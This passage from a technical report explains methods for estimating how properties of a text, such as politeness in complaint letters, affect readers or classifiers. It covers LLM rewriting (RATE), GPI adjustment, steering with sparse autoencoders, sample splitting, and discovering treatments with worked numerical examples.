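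Other audits change the words around the candidate. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job postings shown to six models. Postings that stressed drive and independence lowered the scores of female candidates, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Postings that stressed cooperation partly reversed the penalty.

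Comparing averages can also miss an effect. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The name hardly affected the facts in the summaries, but it did affect the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. A few candidates got unusually warm or cool summaries, while the typical summary stayed the same.

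### What a name changes

Replacing one name with another changes a word or two but can change several properties at once. Hainmueller and colleagues describe a study of attitudes to immigration that varied an immigrant's name, face and country of origin together. Readers may associate each of these with education, language and religion, so the study can't show which association mattered. Varying only the name has the same problem. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names suggest social class as well as race, and that people rate some names as more foreign than others.

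These associations are a problem only if the auditor wants to exclude them. If she wants to estimate the effect of race apart from class, 10,000 more letters with the same names won't help, because race and class are aliased in those names. She would need some names that people rate as similar in class but different in race, and others that they rate as similar in race but different in class. She could then estimate both effects, as in a conjoint experiment. But the ratings would come from people, and f may have learned different associations.

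She could also state the customer's race and occupation outright, but that may be a different treatment. Vohra and Ravikiran cite evidence that models respond more favorably to a group when the text names it than when the text only implies it.

Changing the name may also leave other signals in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models can infer a person's background from the prose of a résumé that has no name on it. If the auditor puts a new name on a real complaint, the rest of the letter may still suggest the original writer's background, and the score would then reflect a combination of name and prose that few real letters contain. Invented letters avoid this conflict, but they are usually plainer than real ones.

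## Rewritten and generated texts

An auditor who has time to write 20 templates can ask a language model for 1,000. The model can also write the same customer's complaint in the other tone, which collections of real letters lack. The auditor gives it a rude complaint, tells it to make the letter polite and change nothing else, and subtracts the score of the original from the score of the rewrite. People can do this editing too, but they are slower and cost more. However, models often change more than the tone, even when told not to.

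### What else a rewrite changes

A language model learns from real texts which words and ideas go together. Imai and Nakamura point out that telling it to change one concept can therefore change others that usually accompany it. For example, polite customers tend to make gentler requests, so a model told to make a complaint polite will probably soften the request as well. Politeness and the strength of the request are then still aliased in the rewritten texts, which is the problem the auditor hoped to avoid.

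In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews and chatbot answers, and told it to change only the property of interest. It also corrected typos nearly every time, and when the text was a question, it often answered it. Two rewrites for sentiment turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". In the negative version of one chatbot answer, a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do became a list of what it "is unable to" do, which changed the facts as well as the sentiment.

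*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language models that grade texts, separates the change in a grade after a rewrite into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the quality that the grade should measure, other unintended changes, and noise. In the complaints office, a rewrite might soften the tone, drop the customer's deadline and correct her spelling. If the classifier f always gives the same text the same score, there is no noise, but the auditor still sees only the total change in score.

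Tighter editing can limit the side effects of rewriting. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model first quote the phrases that carry a property and then edit around them, with instructions to preserve even the errors in the rest of the text. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), which asks models to move texts towards targets such as a given reading difficulty, uses a second model to catch rewrites unrelated to the original, and a person makes the final decision. But fewer side effects can also mean a narrower treatment. In the earlier example, adding "please" and "thank you" to the rude complaint lowered its score by 0.08, while the letter a polite customer would have written scored 0.20 lower.

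### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept the side effects of rewriting and try to subtract them. They study reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers to guide its training. Their method, also called RATE, rewrites each text to the opposite value of the property, then rewrites the result back. It compares the two rewrites and ignores the original.

Suppose that typos lower f's score by 0.05, politeness lowers it by 0.20, and the language model always corrects typos.

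| Version of the complaint | Tone | Typos | Score from f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rude | Yes | 0.45 |
| Rewrite | Polite | No | 0.30 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Rude | No | 0.50 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives −0.15, because the corrected typos offset part of the effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, −0.20.

The general argument divides a letter's properties into three groups: its tone T, properties Z that the language model never alters, such as the topic, and properties ξ that it may alter, such as typos. Assume that the score is a sum,

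f = a(T, Z) + b(ξ).

The original rude letter has ξ = v. The first rewrite has some new value ξ₁ and the second has ξ₂, both of which depend on the language model's choices. Averaged over those choices,

rewrite − original = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + E[b(ξ₁)] − b(v)

rewrite − second rewrite = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + E[b(ξ₁)] − E[b(ξ₂)].

The difference a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) is the effect of politeness. In the second line, the remaining terms cancel if ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, so the side effects may be large and unpredictable as long as they don't depend on whether the model is making a letter polite or rude. If a letter was polite to begin with, the auditor makes it rude, then polite again. Reber and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average over all letters is unbiased, and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of letters.

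The bias from using a single rewrite depends on which letters are in the file. A polite original with typos would score 0.25 and its rude rewrite 0.50, a difference of −0.25. If the file had equal numbers of polite and rude letters and typos were equally common in both, the differences of −0.25 and −0.15 would average to the correct −0.20. If only rude customers made typos, the average would be −0.175.

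### Which errors cancel

Errors do not cancel if the second rewrite reverses them along with the property. Suppose the model softens "by Friday" to "when you have time", as in the earlier example, and restores "by Friday" when it makes the letter rude again. The score falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and then returns to 0.50, so both methods give −0.15 instead of −0.11.

Reber and colleagues suggest checking for side effects by testing whether the second rewrite restores the original distribution of scores. The check would miss this error, because the score returns to exactly 0.50. It would also miss the change to the answer about the degree, whose reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and then rose to 0.109. RATE attributes that drop to negative sentiment, but an answer that reverses the facts might get a low reward whatever its sentiment.

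Interactions cause a different error. Suppose that typos lower the score by 0.05 in rude letters and make no difference in polite ones. In a letter with typos, politeness changes the score from 0.45 to 0.30, an effect of −0.15. RATE compares two letters without typos and gives an estimate of −0.20, which is correct only for letters that had no typos to begin with.

A smaller problem is that one version has been through the language model twice and the other only once. If each pass polishes the letter and raises its score by 0.01, RATE gives −0.21 for originally rude letters and −0.19 for originally polite ones. These errors cancel in an average over equal numbers of both, but not over originally polite letters alone.

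Reber and colleagues call their assumptions sufficient conditions, and say their theorem shows only that imperfect rewrites can sometimes yield a causal estimate. They also tested their method, RATE, in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", got a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite, which began with "Great", got −5.6, and so did the second, which began "It was great". Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an estimate of zero. Across the reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other estimates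 became more negative.

In a second test, the reader was a classifier that predicts whether a review is positive, and the property was length. The researchers selected reviews so that the share of long ones rose from 50 to 100 percent among positive reviews and fell from 50 percent to zero among negative reviews. The simple difference in averages changed greatly. The estimates from a single rewrite were close to zero and became slightly more negative, while RATE's estimates barely changed.

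The typo test suits the method because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting. The true effects on real reward models are unknown. For these models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. One reward model was designed to favour long answers less than an earlier model did, and its improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the simple comparison.

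Side effects of rewriting cancel only in averages that keep the sign of each change, so an auditor who counts how often a model's answer changes needs another control. Yang and colleagues used length-matched paraphrases as the control for MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger change than the control.

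### Adjusting with the writing model's own representation

A clerk can't read three versions of a complaint as if each were new, so Imai and Nakamura's method for human readers, GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), lets the texts differ in many ways and adjusts for the differences afterwards. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* accepted their paper in June 2026. The researcher has an open language model, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, write new texts or repeat existing ones word for word. Each text goes to a randomly chosen reader, and a codebook function labels each text for the property of interest.

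Having the model repeat the text gives the researcher the model's internal representation of it, R. The model must also choose its words deterministically, for example by always taking the most probable one. R then determines the text, so it contains everything in the text that could influence a reader. If the model picked words at random, the text could have properties that R doesn't contain.

R also determines the label, so adjusting for all of it would eliminate overlap. A neural network therefore compresses R into a shorter vector, which Imai and Nakamura call the deconfounder. From this vector, one head predicts the response to texts with the property and another predicts the response to texts without it. The network is trained only to predict the responses. The networks in TextCause and in Gui and Veitch's method are also trained to predict the label. Imai and Nakamura avoid this because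 it pulls information about the label into the vector until the vector determines the label.

A separate model then estimates the propensity score π from the deconfounder, using other data. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the two predicted responses, the double machine learning estimate is the average over all texts of

μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π).

The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct for prediction errors, as in Gui and Veitch's formula.

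### Separability

The method assumes separability, which means that readers respond only to the property of interest and a set of other properties, and that the first can be changed without changing the others. The properties may still be correlated. In a small example from Imai and Nakamura's *Supplementary Materials* (2026), the treatment is a male pronoun and the other property is the mention of a lawyer or doctor. Two thirds of the sentences about lawyers and doctors have a male pronoun, compared with one third of the rest, but an editor can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession.

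In another example, the treatment is the title "Mr." and the other property is a male pronoun. Separability fails because changing "Mrs. Park" to "Mr. Park" in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his". In the complaints office, tone is separable from topic but not clearly from the bluntness of the request, because "Fix it now" is hard to make polite without making the request gentler. An analyst can restore separability by counting the request as part of politeness, but this makes the treatment broader.

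Propensity scores near 0 or 1 are a warning that the assumption has failed. Imai and Nakamura also use a score between 0 and 1 that measures how much the deconfounder's range of values depends on the label, with 0 being best. Neither check shows directly that one property can change without the others. To test this directly, they suggest changing only that property in each text, collecting new responses and checking whether the estimate stays the same.

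### Biographies of politicians

In their simulations, Llama 3, an open model from Meta, wrote 4,000 biographies of invented politicians. The treatment was military background, which the researchers coded as present if the text contained "military", "veteran" or "army". The simulated ratings also depended on each biography's topic and sentiment, but the researchers did not give the estimators these two properties. To make separability fail, they used two overlapping topics, both concerned with politics and college, as the treatment and the confounder. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points. The table shows the average error over 200 simulations.

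| Method | Separable: weak confounding | Separable: moderate | Separable: strong | Not separable: weak | Not separable: moderate | Not separable: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 8.0 | 86.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 44.0 |
| GPI, repeated texts | −0.3 | −1.1 | −15.1 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 66.8 |
| Outcome model with BERT (as in TextCause) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 112 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 116 |
| Double machine learning with BERT (Gui and Veitch) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 208 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 207 |

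When separability held, GPI had the smallest error, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect in 92 or 93 percent of runs. In the strong setting, its average error was about as large as the effect, but its intervals were 96 points wide, so a researcher would know that the estimate was very imprecise. When separability failed, GPI was worse than no adjustment in all three settings, and its intervals never contained the true effect. A researcher could have noticed a problem, because many of the propensity scores for texts without the property were close to zero.

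The comparison favours GPI somewhat, because the researchers tuned its network architecture on the weak setting. For two settings, the supplement lists a typical error for the BERT outcome model that is smaller than its average error, which is arithmetically impossible.

The researchers then used real ratings from Fong and Grimmer's 2016 experiment, in which 1,886 people rated up to four Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. They also applied the methods to the Hong Kong survey. Fong and Grimmer had combined its arguments at random, so an ordinary regression on the arguments gives a good estimate of the effect of the US commitment, which the researchers could use to check the methods' results.

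| Method | Military background | Hong Kong, 2019 | Hong Kong, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the randomized arguments | – | 5.2 (1.8 to 8.6) | 2.7 (0.3 to 5.1) |
| GPI | 4.9 (1.9 to 8.6) | 6.2 (2.8 to 9.6) | 2.0 (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| Outcome model with BERT | −4.3 (−4.3 to −4.2) | 26.6 (25.5 to 27.7) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |
| Double machine learning with BERT | 45.7 (33.7 to 57.7) | 24.4 (20.2 to 28.6) | 2.8 (−0.5 to 6.1) |

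GPI's estimates were close to the regression's both times, while those from the BERT methods were far off in 2019 and close in 2020. The 2019 result is the best evidence for GPI, although random combination also makes the property about as separable as possible. The true effect for the biographies is unknown, but an effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe, and all 5,291 propensity scores from the BERT methods were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

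GPI's own interval for the biographies may be too narrow. Only 7 percent of the ratings were of a biography with a military background. Each of the 1,246 biographies received about four ratings, but Imai and Nakamura assume that the observations are independent. As with the 20 templates, the number of texts limits what can be learned from the ratings.

### Steering the model while it writes

Instructing a model to make a text "polite" gives only rough control over the change, because the result depends on how the model interprets the word. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change the model's internal state instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that represents a language model's activations (the numbers inside it at a given layer) as a combination of features. There are many thousands of features, but only a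 few are active at a time, and people can often say what a feature stands for, such as insults or Marxism.

The procedure begins with labelled texts, for example public comments at council meetings in California, which a dataset scores for civility. The researchers look for features that distinguish civil comments from uncivil ones. They rank them by how consistently a simple classifier relies on them, then choose by hand those that make sense as hypotheses. Then a language model writes a reply to each comment. While it writes, they add a multiple of the chosen feature's direction d to the activations a:

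a′ = a + α · ‖a‖ · d.

The factor ‖a‖, the length of a, keeps the push in proportion to the current state, and α sets its strength.

Steering has side effects too. In one example, researchers increased a feature for insults while a model replied to a member of the public who had asked a council to ban leaf blowers because of air pollution. With no steering, the reply supported the ban. At a strength of 0.2, it opposed the ban politely. At 0.5, it was shorter and accused the speaker of "environmental obscurity". Comparing the first and last replies would confuse the effect of insults with that of disagreement.

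Feldman and colleagues judge features by whether their intensity rises steadily with α and whether another model rates the text as coherent. Features from the middle layers did best in all three language models they tried. As written, the intensity formula uses the steered activations, so part of the measured intensity may come from the steering itself rather than from the words of the text.

### Removing the treatment from the controls

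The difference in average response between high-intensity and low-intensity texts is a biased estimate of the treatment's effect if steering also changed other properties that affect the response. Adjusting for a text's full embedding, a vector that another model computes from the text, fails because the embedding predicts the intensity almost perfectly. Feldman and colleagues instead remove information about the treatment from the embedding and adjust for the result, called a residualized embedding. They remove the information either by predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment label and subtracting the prediction, or by dropping the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

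They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other properties still differ between treated and untreated texts after the adjustment, and L is how strongly those properties can affect the response. Their proof gives the tighter bound Lδ. In the office with 200 letters, suppose the adjustment removes none of the difference in topic. The share of fee letters differs by 0.6 between polite and rude letters, and topic changes the wait by 10 days, so Lδ is 6 days. The naive estimate of +5 days differs from the true effect of −1 day by exactly 6 days.

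The bound does not guarantee that residualization makes δ small, and in this office it doesn't. If we code a letter about a fee as 1 and a letter about a stolen card as 0, the average is 0.8 among polite letters and 0.2 among rude ones. Subtracting these averages gives the following values:

| | Disputed fee | Stolen card |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Rude | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The new variable averages zero for both tones, so a linear regression that includes it still estimates that politeness delays the answer by five days, the same failure as with LEACE. A more flexible model can do no better, because the four values are all different, so each one identifies the letter's tone and overlap fails again.

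The simulations in the paper don't test for this problem. Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts, removed the incoherent ones, and compared those in the top fifth of intensity with those in the bottom fifth. No person read the texts, and the researchers simulated the responses from the residualized embeddings, with an average treatment effect of 5. The table shows the average size of the bias for features that responded reasonably well to steering.

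| Writing model | Full embedding | Residualized number by number | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

The results show that adjusting for a full embedding can hide most of an effect. They provide little evidence about confounding, because the researchers had removed the average difference between the two groups from the variables that the simulated responses depend on. With such responses, the plain difference in means might have done well, but the paper doesn't report it. Number-by-number residualization was unstable for features that responded poorly to steering. With Qwen, its average bias for these features was 379, compared with 0.8 for dropping the first component.

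### Putting a classifier in the reader's place

RATE already uses a model as the reader, so it applies to f unchanged. It would also work with clerks, if different clerks read the two rewrites and the analyst compared averages. GPI and the steering method are meant for human readers, though only GPI was tested with real ones. Neither mathematically requires human readers, so their estimators would run as before if f scored the texts. But an auditor who can query f has less need of these estimators, because she can steer or rewrite a complaint, score both versions and inspect what else changed, without learning a deconfounder from thousands of responses.

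GPI remains useful to an outside researcher who has only old letters and their scores. She can have an open model repeat the letters and use its representations of them to adjust for confounding. She would still have to check overlap, because an outcome model could extrapolate wrongly from one tone to the other, as in the earlier example.

### When the writer is also the reader

Suppose the bank's classifier is a language model, and the auditor uses the same model to write or repeat the letters. If she applies GPI and takes R from the state that f uses for its score, the estimate can be zero. The score then depends on R only through the number w · R, where w is the fixed vector of weights that f applies to that state. The network that learns the deconfounder can fit every score perfectly by keeping only this number. The two heads then give equal predictions for each letter, so μ₁ − μ₀ is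 zero, and the correction terms are zero because the predictions have no errors.

Polite and rude letters often get similar scores, so the propensity given w · R can look normal, and the usual warning may not appear either. The deconfounder changes with the tone, which violates separability, but nothing in the training prevents this. The risk is smaller if R comes from a different task. Imai and Nakamura note that one text can have several internal representations, depending on the prompt, and a model's state when it repeats a letter differs from its state when it scores one.

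Rewriting has other problems when the same model rewrites the letters and scores their urgency. When the model is asked for a polite letter, it will choose phrases that its training connects with politeness, and those phrases may affect its urgency score more than the courtesies of real customers do. RATE can't remove this error, because the phrases change with the tone. If f also favors text in its own style, RATE does remove that advantage, provided it is the same for both tones. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would include the advantage in the effect of politeness.

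The model may also leave some letters unchanged. If it mistakes a sarcastic complaint for a polite one, the auditor records no effect for a letter that a person would call rude. Using a second model for the rewrites, as Reber and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the rewriter and the audited model share such errors. Models with similar training data may still share some, so the auditor should also read a sample of the letters herself.

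*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) deliberately uses one model for both roles. The model classifies a text, makes the smallest edit that should reverse its classification, and then classifies the edited text. This tests whether the model can produce an edit that changes its answer. It doesn't estimate the effect of politeness or any other concept, because the instruction specifies the result and leaves the model to choose what to change. If an auditor asked f to edit rude complaints until their scores fell, and most of the edits added courtesies, she would learn one way to lower the score, but not how much writing politely lowers it for an ordinary customer.

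## Treatments discovered in the data

So far, this report has assumed that the analyst knows which property she wants to study. But a bank may not know whether tone, length or some phrase gets certain complaints answered faster. It could run an algorithm on the letters and their waiting times to find which kinds of wording go with short waits. This is a good way to generate hypotheses, but the analyst can't use the same letters to estimate the effect of whatever she finds.

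### Why the same letters can't serve twice

Egami and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary experiment in which four people write short texts. Persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes otherwise, while persons 3 and 4 write about polarization if treated and immigration otherwise. Treatment is assigned at random, and the researcher decides on categories after reading the texts. If persons 1 and 2 are treated, she sees only morals and immigration, and makes those her two categories. If persons 3 and 4 are treated, her categories are taxes and polarization. If persons 1 and 3 are treated, she sees all four subjects.

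The effect being measured therefore depends on who got the treatment. Person 1's coded answer can change because other people's assignments changed, even if person 1 writes the same words. Egami and colleagues call this an analyst-induced violation, because the participants never influenced one another. This dependence also makes the usual questions about an estimator meaningless. Bias is the gap between the true effect and the average estimate over many repetitions of the experiment, but here each repetition has its own true effect.

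The same thing happens when the text is the treatment. Suppose an algorithm looks for the wording that best separates fast answers from slow ones. It may pick thanks in one repetition, because the quickest clerks happened to get letters with thanks in them, and dates in another, because they happened to get letters with dates. A letter that contains thanks but no date is then treated in the first repetition and untreated in the second, even though its text is the same.

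A more familiar problem is overfitting. Suppose an analyst has 200 letters and 1,000 candidate phrases, each of which occurs in half of the letters. No phrase affects the wait, and waits have a standard deviation of 5 days. The standard error for any one phrase is 0.7 days, so about 50 phrases will look significant at the 5 percent level, and the largest apparent effect will typically be about 2.4 days. Rereading the letters won't protect the analyst from these false findings, because people are good at inventing reasons why a phrase should matter.

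### Splitting the sample

Egami and colleagues recommend randomly dividing the texts into a training set for discovery and a test set for estimation. The analyst can search the training set as often as she likes. When she has found a property, she fixes the codebook function, records the property's name, and applies the function once to the test set. Because the codebook no longer depends on the test responses, each test text's label and the meaning of the effect are fixed. A phrase that looked important by chance in the training set will usually show no effect in the test set.

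The analyst may use the test set only once, and this rule covers even preliminary steps such as deciding which rare words to drop. Egami and colleagues suggest that a survey firm could hold the data back. In their own experiment, which asked 1,000 respondents how to punish illegal entry to the United States, they realized after opening the test set that some of their names for the discovered topics were wrong. Renaming the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 people.

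The main drawback of splitting the data is less precise estimates. With half of the letters in the test set, the standard error is 1.41 times as large as with all of them, and with a third it is 1.73 times as large. But if the training set is too small, the algorithm may miss the property or find a vague version of it. Egami and colleagues suggest an even split by default, though the choice is easier with a large collection. They used only a tenth of 113,424 complaints to the US consumer agency for discovery, which increased the standard errors by about 5 percent.

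Gui and Veitch's five-way split avoids this loss by holding out each group in turn. That works when the treatment is politeness in every group. In discovery, each turn could produce a different treatment, and averaging the five effects would then make no sense. An analyst who reads the texts also can't forget in the second turn what she saw in the first.

Different splits of the data can lead to different treatments being discovered, though each split still gives a valid estimate for the treatment found in it. Egami and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from 13,246 political blog posts and fitted a topic model to each sample. The topics were fairly stable across samples of 5,000 posts and less stable across samples of 1,000.

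### The supervised Indian buffet process

Fong and Grimmer's discovery algorithm is named after an older statistical model, in which texts acquire properties the way diners choose dishes from a buffet.

1. Each text has a row of switches, one for each property, and every switch is on or off. The properties have no names yet.
2. Each property makes some words more frequent and others less frequent. The model treats a text's word frequencies as the sum of the contributions from its switched-on properties, plus noise.
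3. Each property also adds something to the reader's response or subtracts something from it, again with noise.
4. Starting from a guess, the algorithm adjusts the switches, the word patterns and the effects in turn until they hardly change. Because it has to account for both words and responses, it favours properties that matter to readers.
5. The researcher repeats this with different settings, compares the results and chooses the one whose word patterns are easiest to interpret.
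6. In the test set, the algorithm sets the switches from the words alone. An ordinary regression of the responses on the switches then estimates the effects.

Step 6 must not use the responses. If the algorithm had data showing that a test letter got a fast answer, it would be more likely to mark the letter as having a property that was associated with fast answers in training. The property would then appear to speed up answers even if it had no effect.

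Fong and Grimmer use on/off switches because one can change while the others stay the same. Topic models instead describe a text by shares that add up to one. If a letter is 50 percent fees, 30 percent thanks and 20 percent threats, raising the share of thanks must lower another share, and the analyst can't tell which change affected the clerk.

They first applied the method to the biography ratings that Imai and Nakamura later reanalysed, using half the ratings for discovery and half for estimation. Two of the ten properties it found concerned military service, and these raised ratings by 3.2 and 4.0 points on a 100-point scale. Legal experience and previous political experience each lowered ratings by 2.3 points. Each biography had about four ratings, so unless the researchers kept these together, many biographies were in both halves. The quirks of a biography could then influence both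 the discovery and the estimate.

### Trump's tweets

Fong and Grimmer avoided that risk in their later study of Donald Trump's tweets from February to October 2017. YouGov had averaged its panel's ratings of each tweet, from "Terrible" (−200) to "Great" (200), separately for Democrats, Independents and Republicans. They put two thirds of the tweets in the training set and one third in the test set, keeping each tweet's three averages in the same set. They extended the algorithm to let effects differ by party, ran it 45 times and chose the run with the most interesting treatments. The table shows the effects in the test set, with standard errors in brackets.

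| Characteristic words | Subject | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake, news, media, cnn, hillary | Attacks on the media or Hillary Clinton | −45.2 (5.2) | −31.8 (4.0) | −18.9 (3.3) |
| cuts, strange, tax, luther, stock | The economy, and Luther Strange's campaign for the Senate | 10.6 (8.9) | 10.9 (7.0) | 16.5 (5.6) |
| obamacare, senators, repeal, healthcare | Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | −35.9 (4.8) | −25.7 (3.7) | −10.3 (3.0) |
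| flotus, anthem, melania, nfl, prayers | Protests during the national anthem, and other symbolic subjects | 18.1 (8.4) | 22.7 (6.5) | 16.9 (5.3) |
| prime, minister, korea, north, stock | Foreign policy, and the stock market | 34.1 (7.4) | 18.8 (5.8) | 7.8 (4.7) |

Each property changed ratings in the same direction in all three groups. Adjusting for positive sentiment shrank the effect of the attacks from −45.22 to −33.83 among Democrats and from −18.91 to −15.28 among Republicans. Fong and Grimmer suggest that Republicans liked Trump as a conventional Republican and that his quarrels with the media were a liability. Republicans still rated the attacks about 80 points above the midpoint, so they liked these tweets, but less than others.

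One of the figures for Democrats is probably a misprint. Positive sentiment raised Democrats' ratings by 23.74 points, so the bias formula used earlier for Republicans, with the same gap of 0.27 in positive sentiment, implies that the adjustment should change the effect of the attacks by 0.27 × 23.74, or 6.4 points. The published change is 11.4. The other 14 effects in the table all change by the amount the formula implies, to within 0.2 points. An original estimate of −40.22 or an adjusted one of −38.83 would fit, and either way the attacks are very unpopular with Democrats.

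Splitting the sample doesn't address the remaining assumptions. Many panel members had probably seen the tweets, and the news coverage of them, before YouGov surveyed them. Fong and Grimmer count that coverage as part of the treatment, so the effects include those of the coverage as well as the words.

### Does a cluster of words name one property?

Several of the clusters in the table combine unrelated subjects. Suppose that tweets about foreign policy raised Democrats' ratings by 50 points, that tweets about the stock market raised them by 10, and that the last cluster was 60 percent foreign policy and 40 percent stock market. The effect of the cluster would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 points, close to the actual estimate. That estimate would be correct for the cluster but not for either subject, and it would be smaller in a new batch of tweets with a larger share about the stock market.

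The split can't reveal this, because the same mixture appears in the test set. Egami and colleagues ask for high fidelity between a label and the texts it describes, meaning that the texts should not surprise someone who has read the label. They note that researchers are tempted to choose broad labels, which make findings sound more important. "Foreign policy" would be such a label here.

Their own analysis of complaints shows how much the interpretation of a cluster depends on its label. The algorithm found eight clusters, and one that they named "detailed complaint" made a prompt response more likely. Its most characteristic word was "xxxx", the string that replaces personal details in the published complaints. Letters with many masked names and dates may well be detailed, but a researcher would want to check by having people rate how detailed the test letters are and then estimating the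 effect of those ratings. Most of the other clusters were subjects such as mortgages and debt collection. Letters about debt collection got fewer prompt responses, which is useful to know, but customers can't change the subject of their complaint to get a prompt response.

### Searching only for what a writer can change

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, look for features of a text that affect the response and that a writer could change. For example, computer science courses may fill faster than chemistry courses, but a chemistry instructor who wants more students can change only how she describes her course. Wibisono and Wang therefore split the representation of a text into content, which the user defines and which must stay the same, and style, which is everything else.

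Their algorithm first predicts the response from the content and the known circumstances, such as the course level. It then searches for a style score f, between 0 and 1, that is high where the actual response exceeds the prediction. It maximizes

E[ f(A, X) · (Y − m(R, X)) ],

where A is the text, X the circumstances, R the content, Y the response and m the predicted response. Applied to the office with 200 letters, the calculation looks like this.

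| Letters | Number | Actual wait | Average wait for the topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card, polite | 20 | 4 days | 4.8 days | −0.8 |
| Stolen card, rude | 80 | 5 days | 4.8 days | +0.2 |
| Disputed fee, polite | 80 | 14 days | 14.2 days | −0.2 |
| Disputed fee, rude | 20 | 15 days | 14.2 days | +0.8 |

A search for shorter waits picks out the polite letters in both topics, although polite letters wait five days longer overall. The formula gives (20 × −0.8 + 80 × −0.2) / 200 = −0.16, which is the true effect of −1 day multiplied by 0.2 × 0.8, the shares of polite and rude letters within each topic. Multiplying by these shares keeps the search from favouring very rare features with large apparent effects.

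Wibisono and Wang tested the method on comments from Yahoo Answers, with simulated responses that depended on how formal each comment was. On held-out comments, the feature it found had a value of 1.4 by this formula, compared with 2.0 for a perfect split into formal and informal comments and 0.24 for the best split by topic. In another test, informal comments did better in casual threads and formal ones did better in threads where people wanted advice, and the method found both patterns.

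These tests are easier than real data, because one known property produced the responses. Wibisono and Wang prove that the best score from an unrestricted search is high for every text expected to do better than its content predicts, whatever the reason. If clerks answered polite, short or well-punctuated letters faster, the resulting feature would be a mixture of all three. Wibisono and Wang advise comparing high-scoring and low-scoring texts to work out what the feature is, which brings back the problem of naming clusters.

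Separating style from content is also difficult. The researchers examined two existing representations meant to capture only style, and a simple program could use each to tell food reviews from drink reviews, with 97 and 96 percent accuracy. They trained their own representation to separate the two better, but if some content remains in the style part, the search can find subject matter again.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

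*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for discovering features of texts that predict a response. It trains a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent the texts, which gives a long list of features, and then selects the most predictive ones. A language model compares texts in which a selected feature is active with texts in which it isn't, and writes a short description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" for a feature of news headlines. *Position* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that the descriptions predicted responses better than hypotheses from topic models or from prompting a language model directly.

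The discovered features predict the response but may not cause it. For example, headlines that mention surprise may be mostly about celebrities, and the subject could explain the response. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step can use any statistical model, so a researcher can choose features that predict the response among texts on the same subject. In the complaints office, a search across all topics would probably return "mentions a stolen card", while a search within topics could return politeness.

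The description also creates a second codebook, because the analyst found a feature that is active in certain letters but will report the effect of what the description says. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common check, in which a language model predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active, and the predictions are compared with where it is active. If they match poorly, the analyst should relabel the held-out texts by the description and estimate the effect again.

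Many hypotheses discovered in data fail when tested. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied transcripts from language-model agents and found that only 9 of 20 hypotheses from single features were both interpretable and useful for prediction. When the researchers grouped related features first, 26 of 29 hypotheses met both criteria.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the split. If the autoencoder was trained on a different collection of texts, its features don't depend on the responses, so the analyst can test all of them on all of her data. This requires a stricter test. With 10,000 features and a simple correction for multiple tests, an effect must be 4.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant. With an even split and one feature carried over to the test set, the threshold is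 only 2.8 of the same full-data standard errors, but the split helps only if the right feature stands out in the training half.

### Concepts found by looking at a classifier

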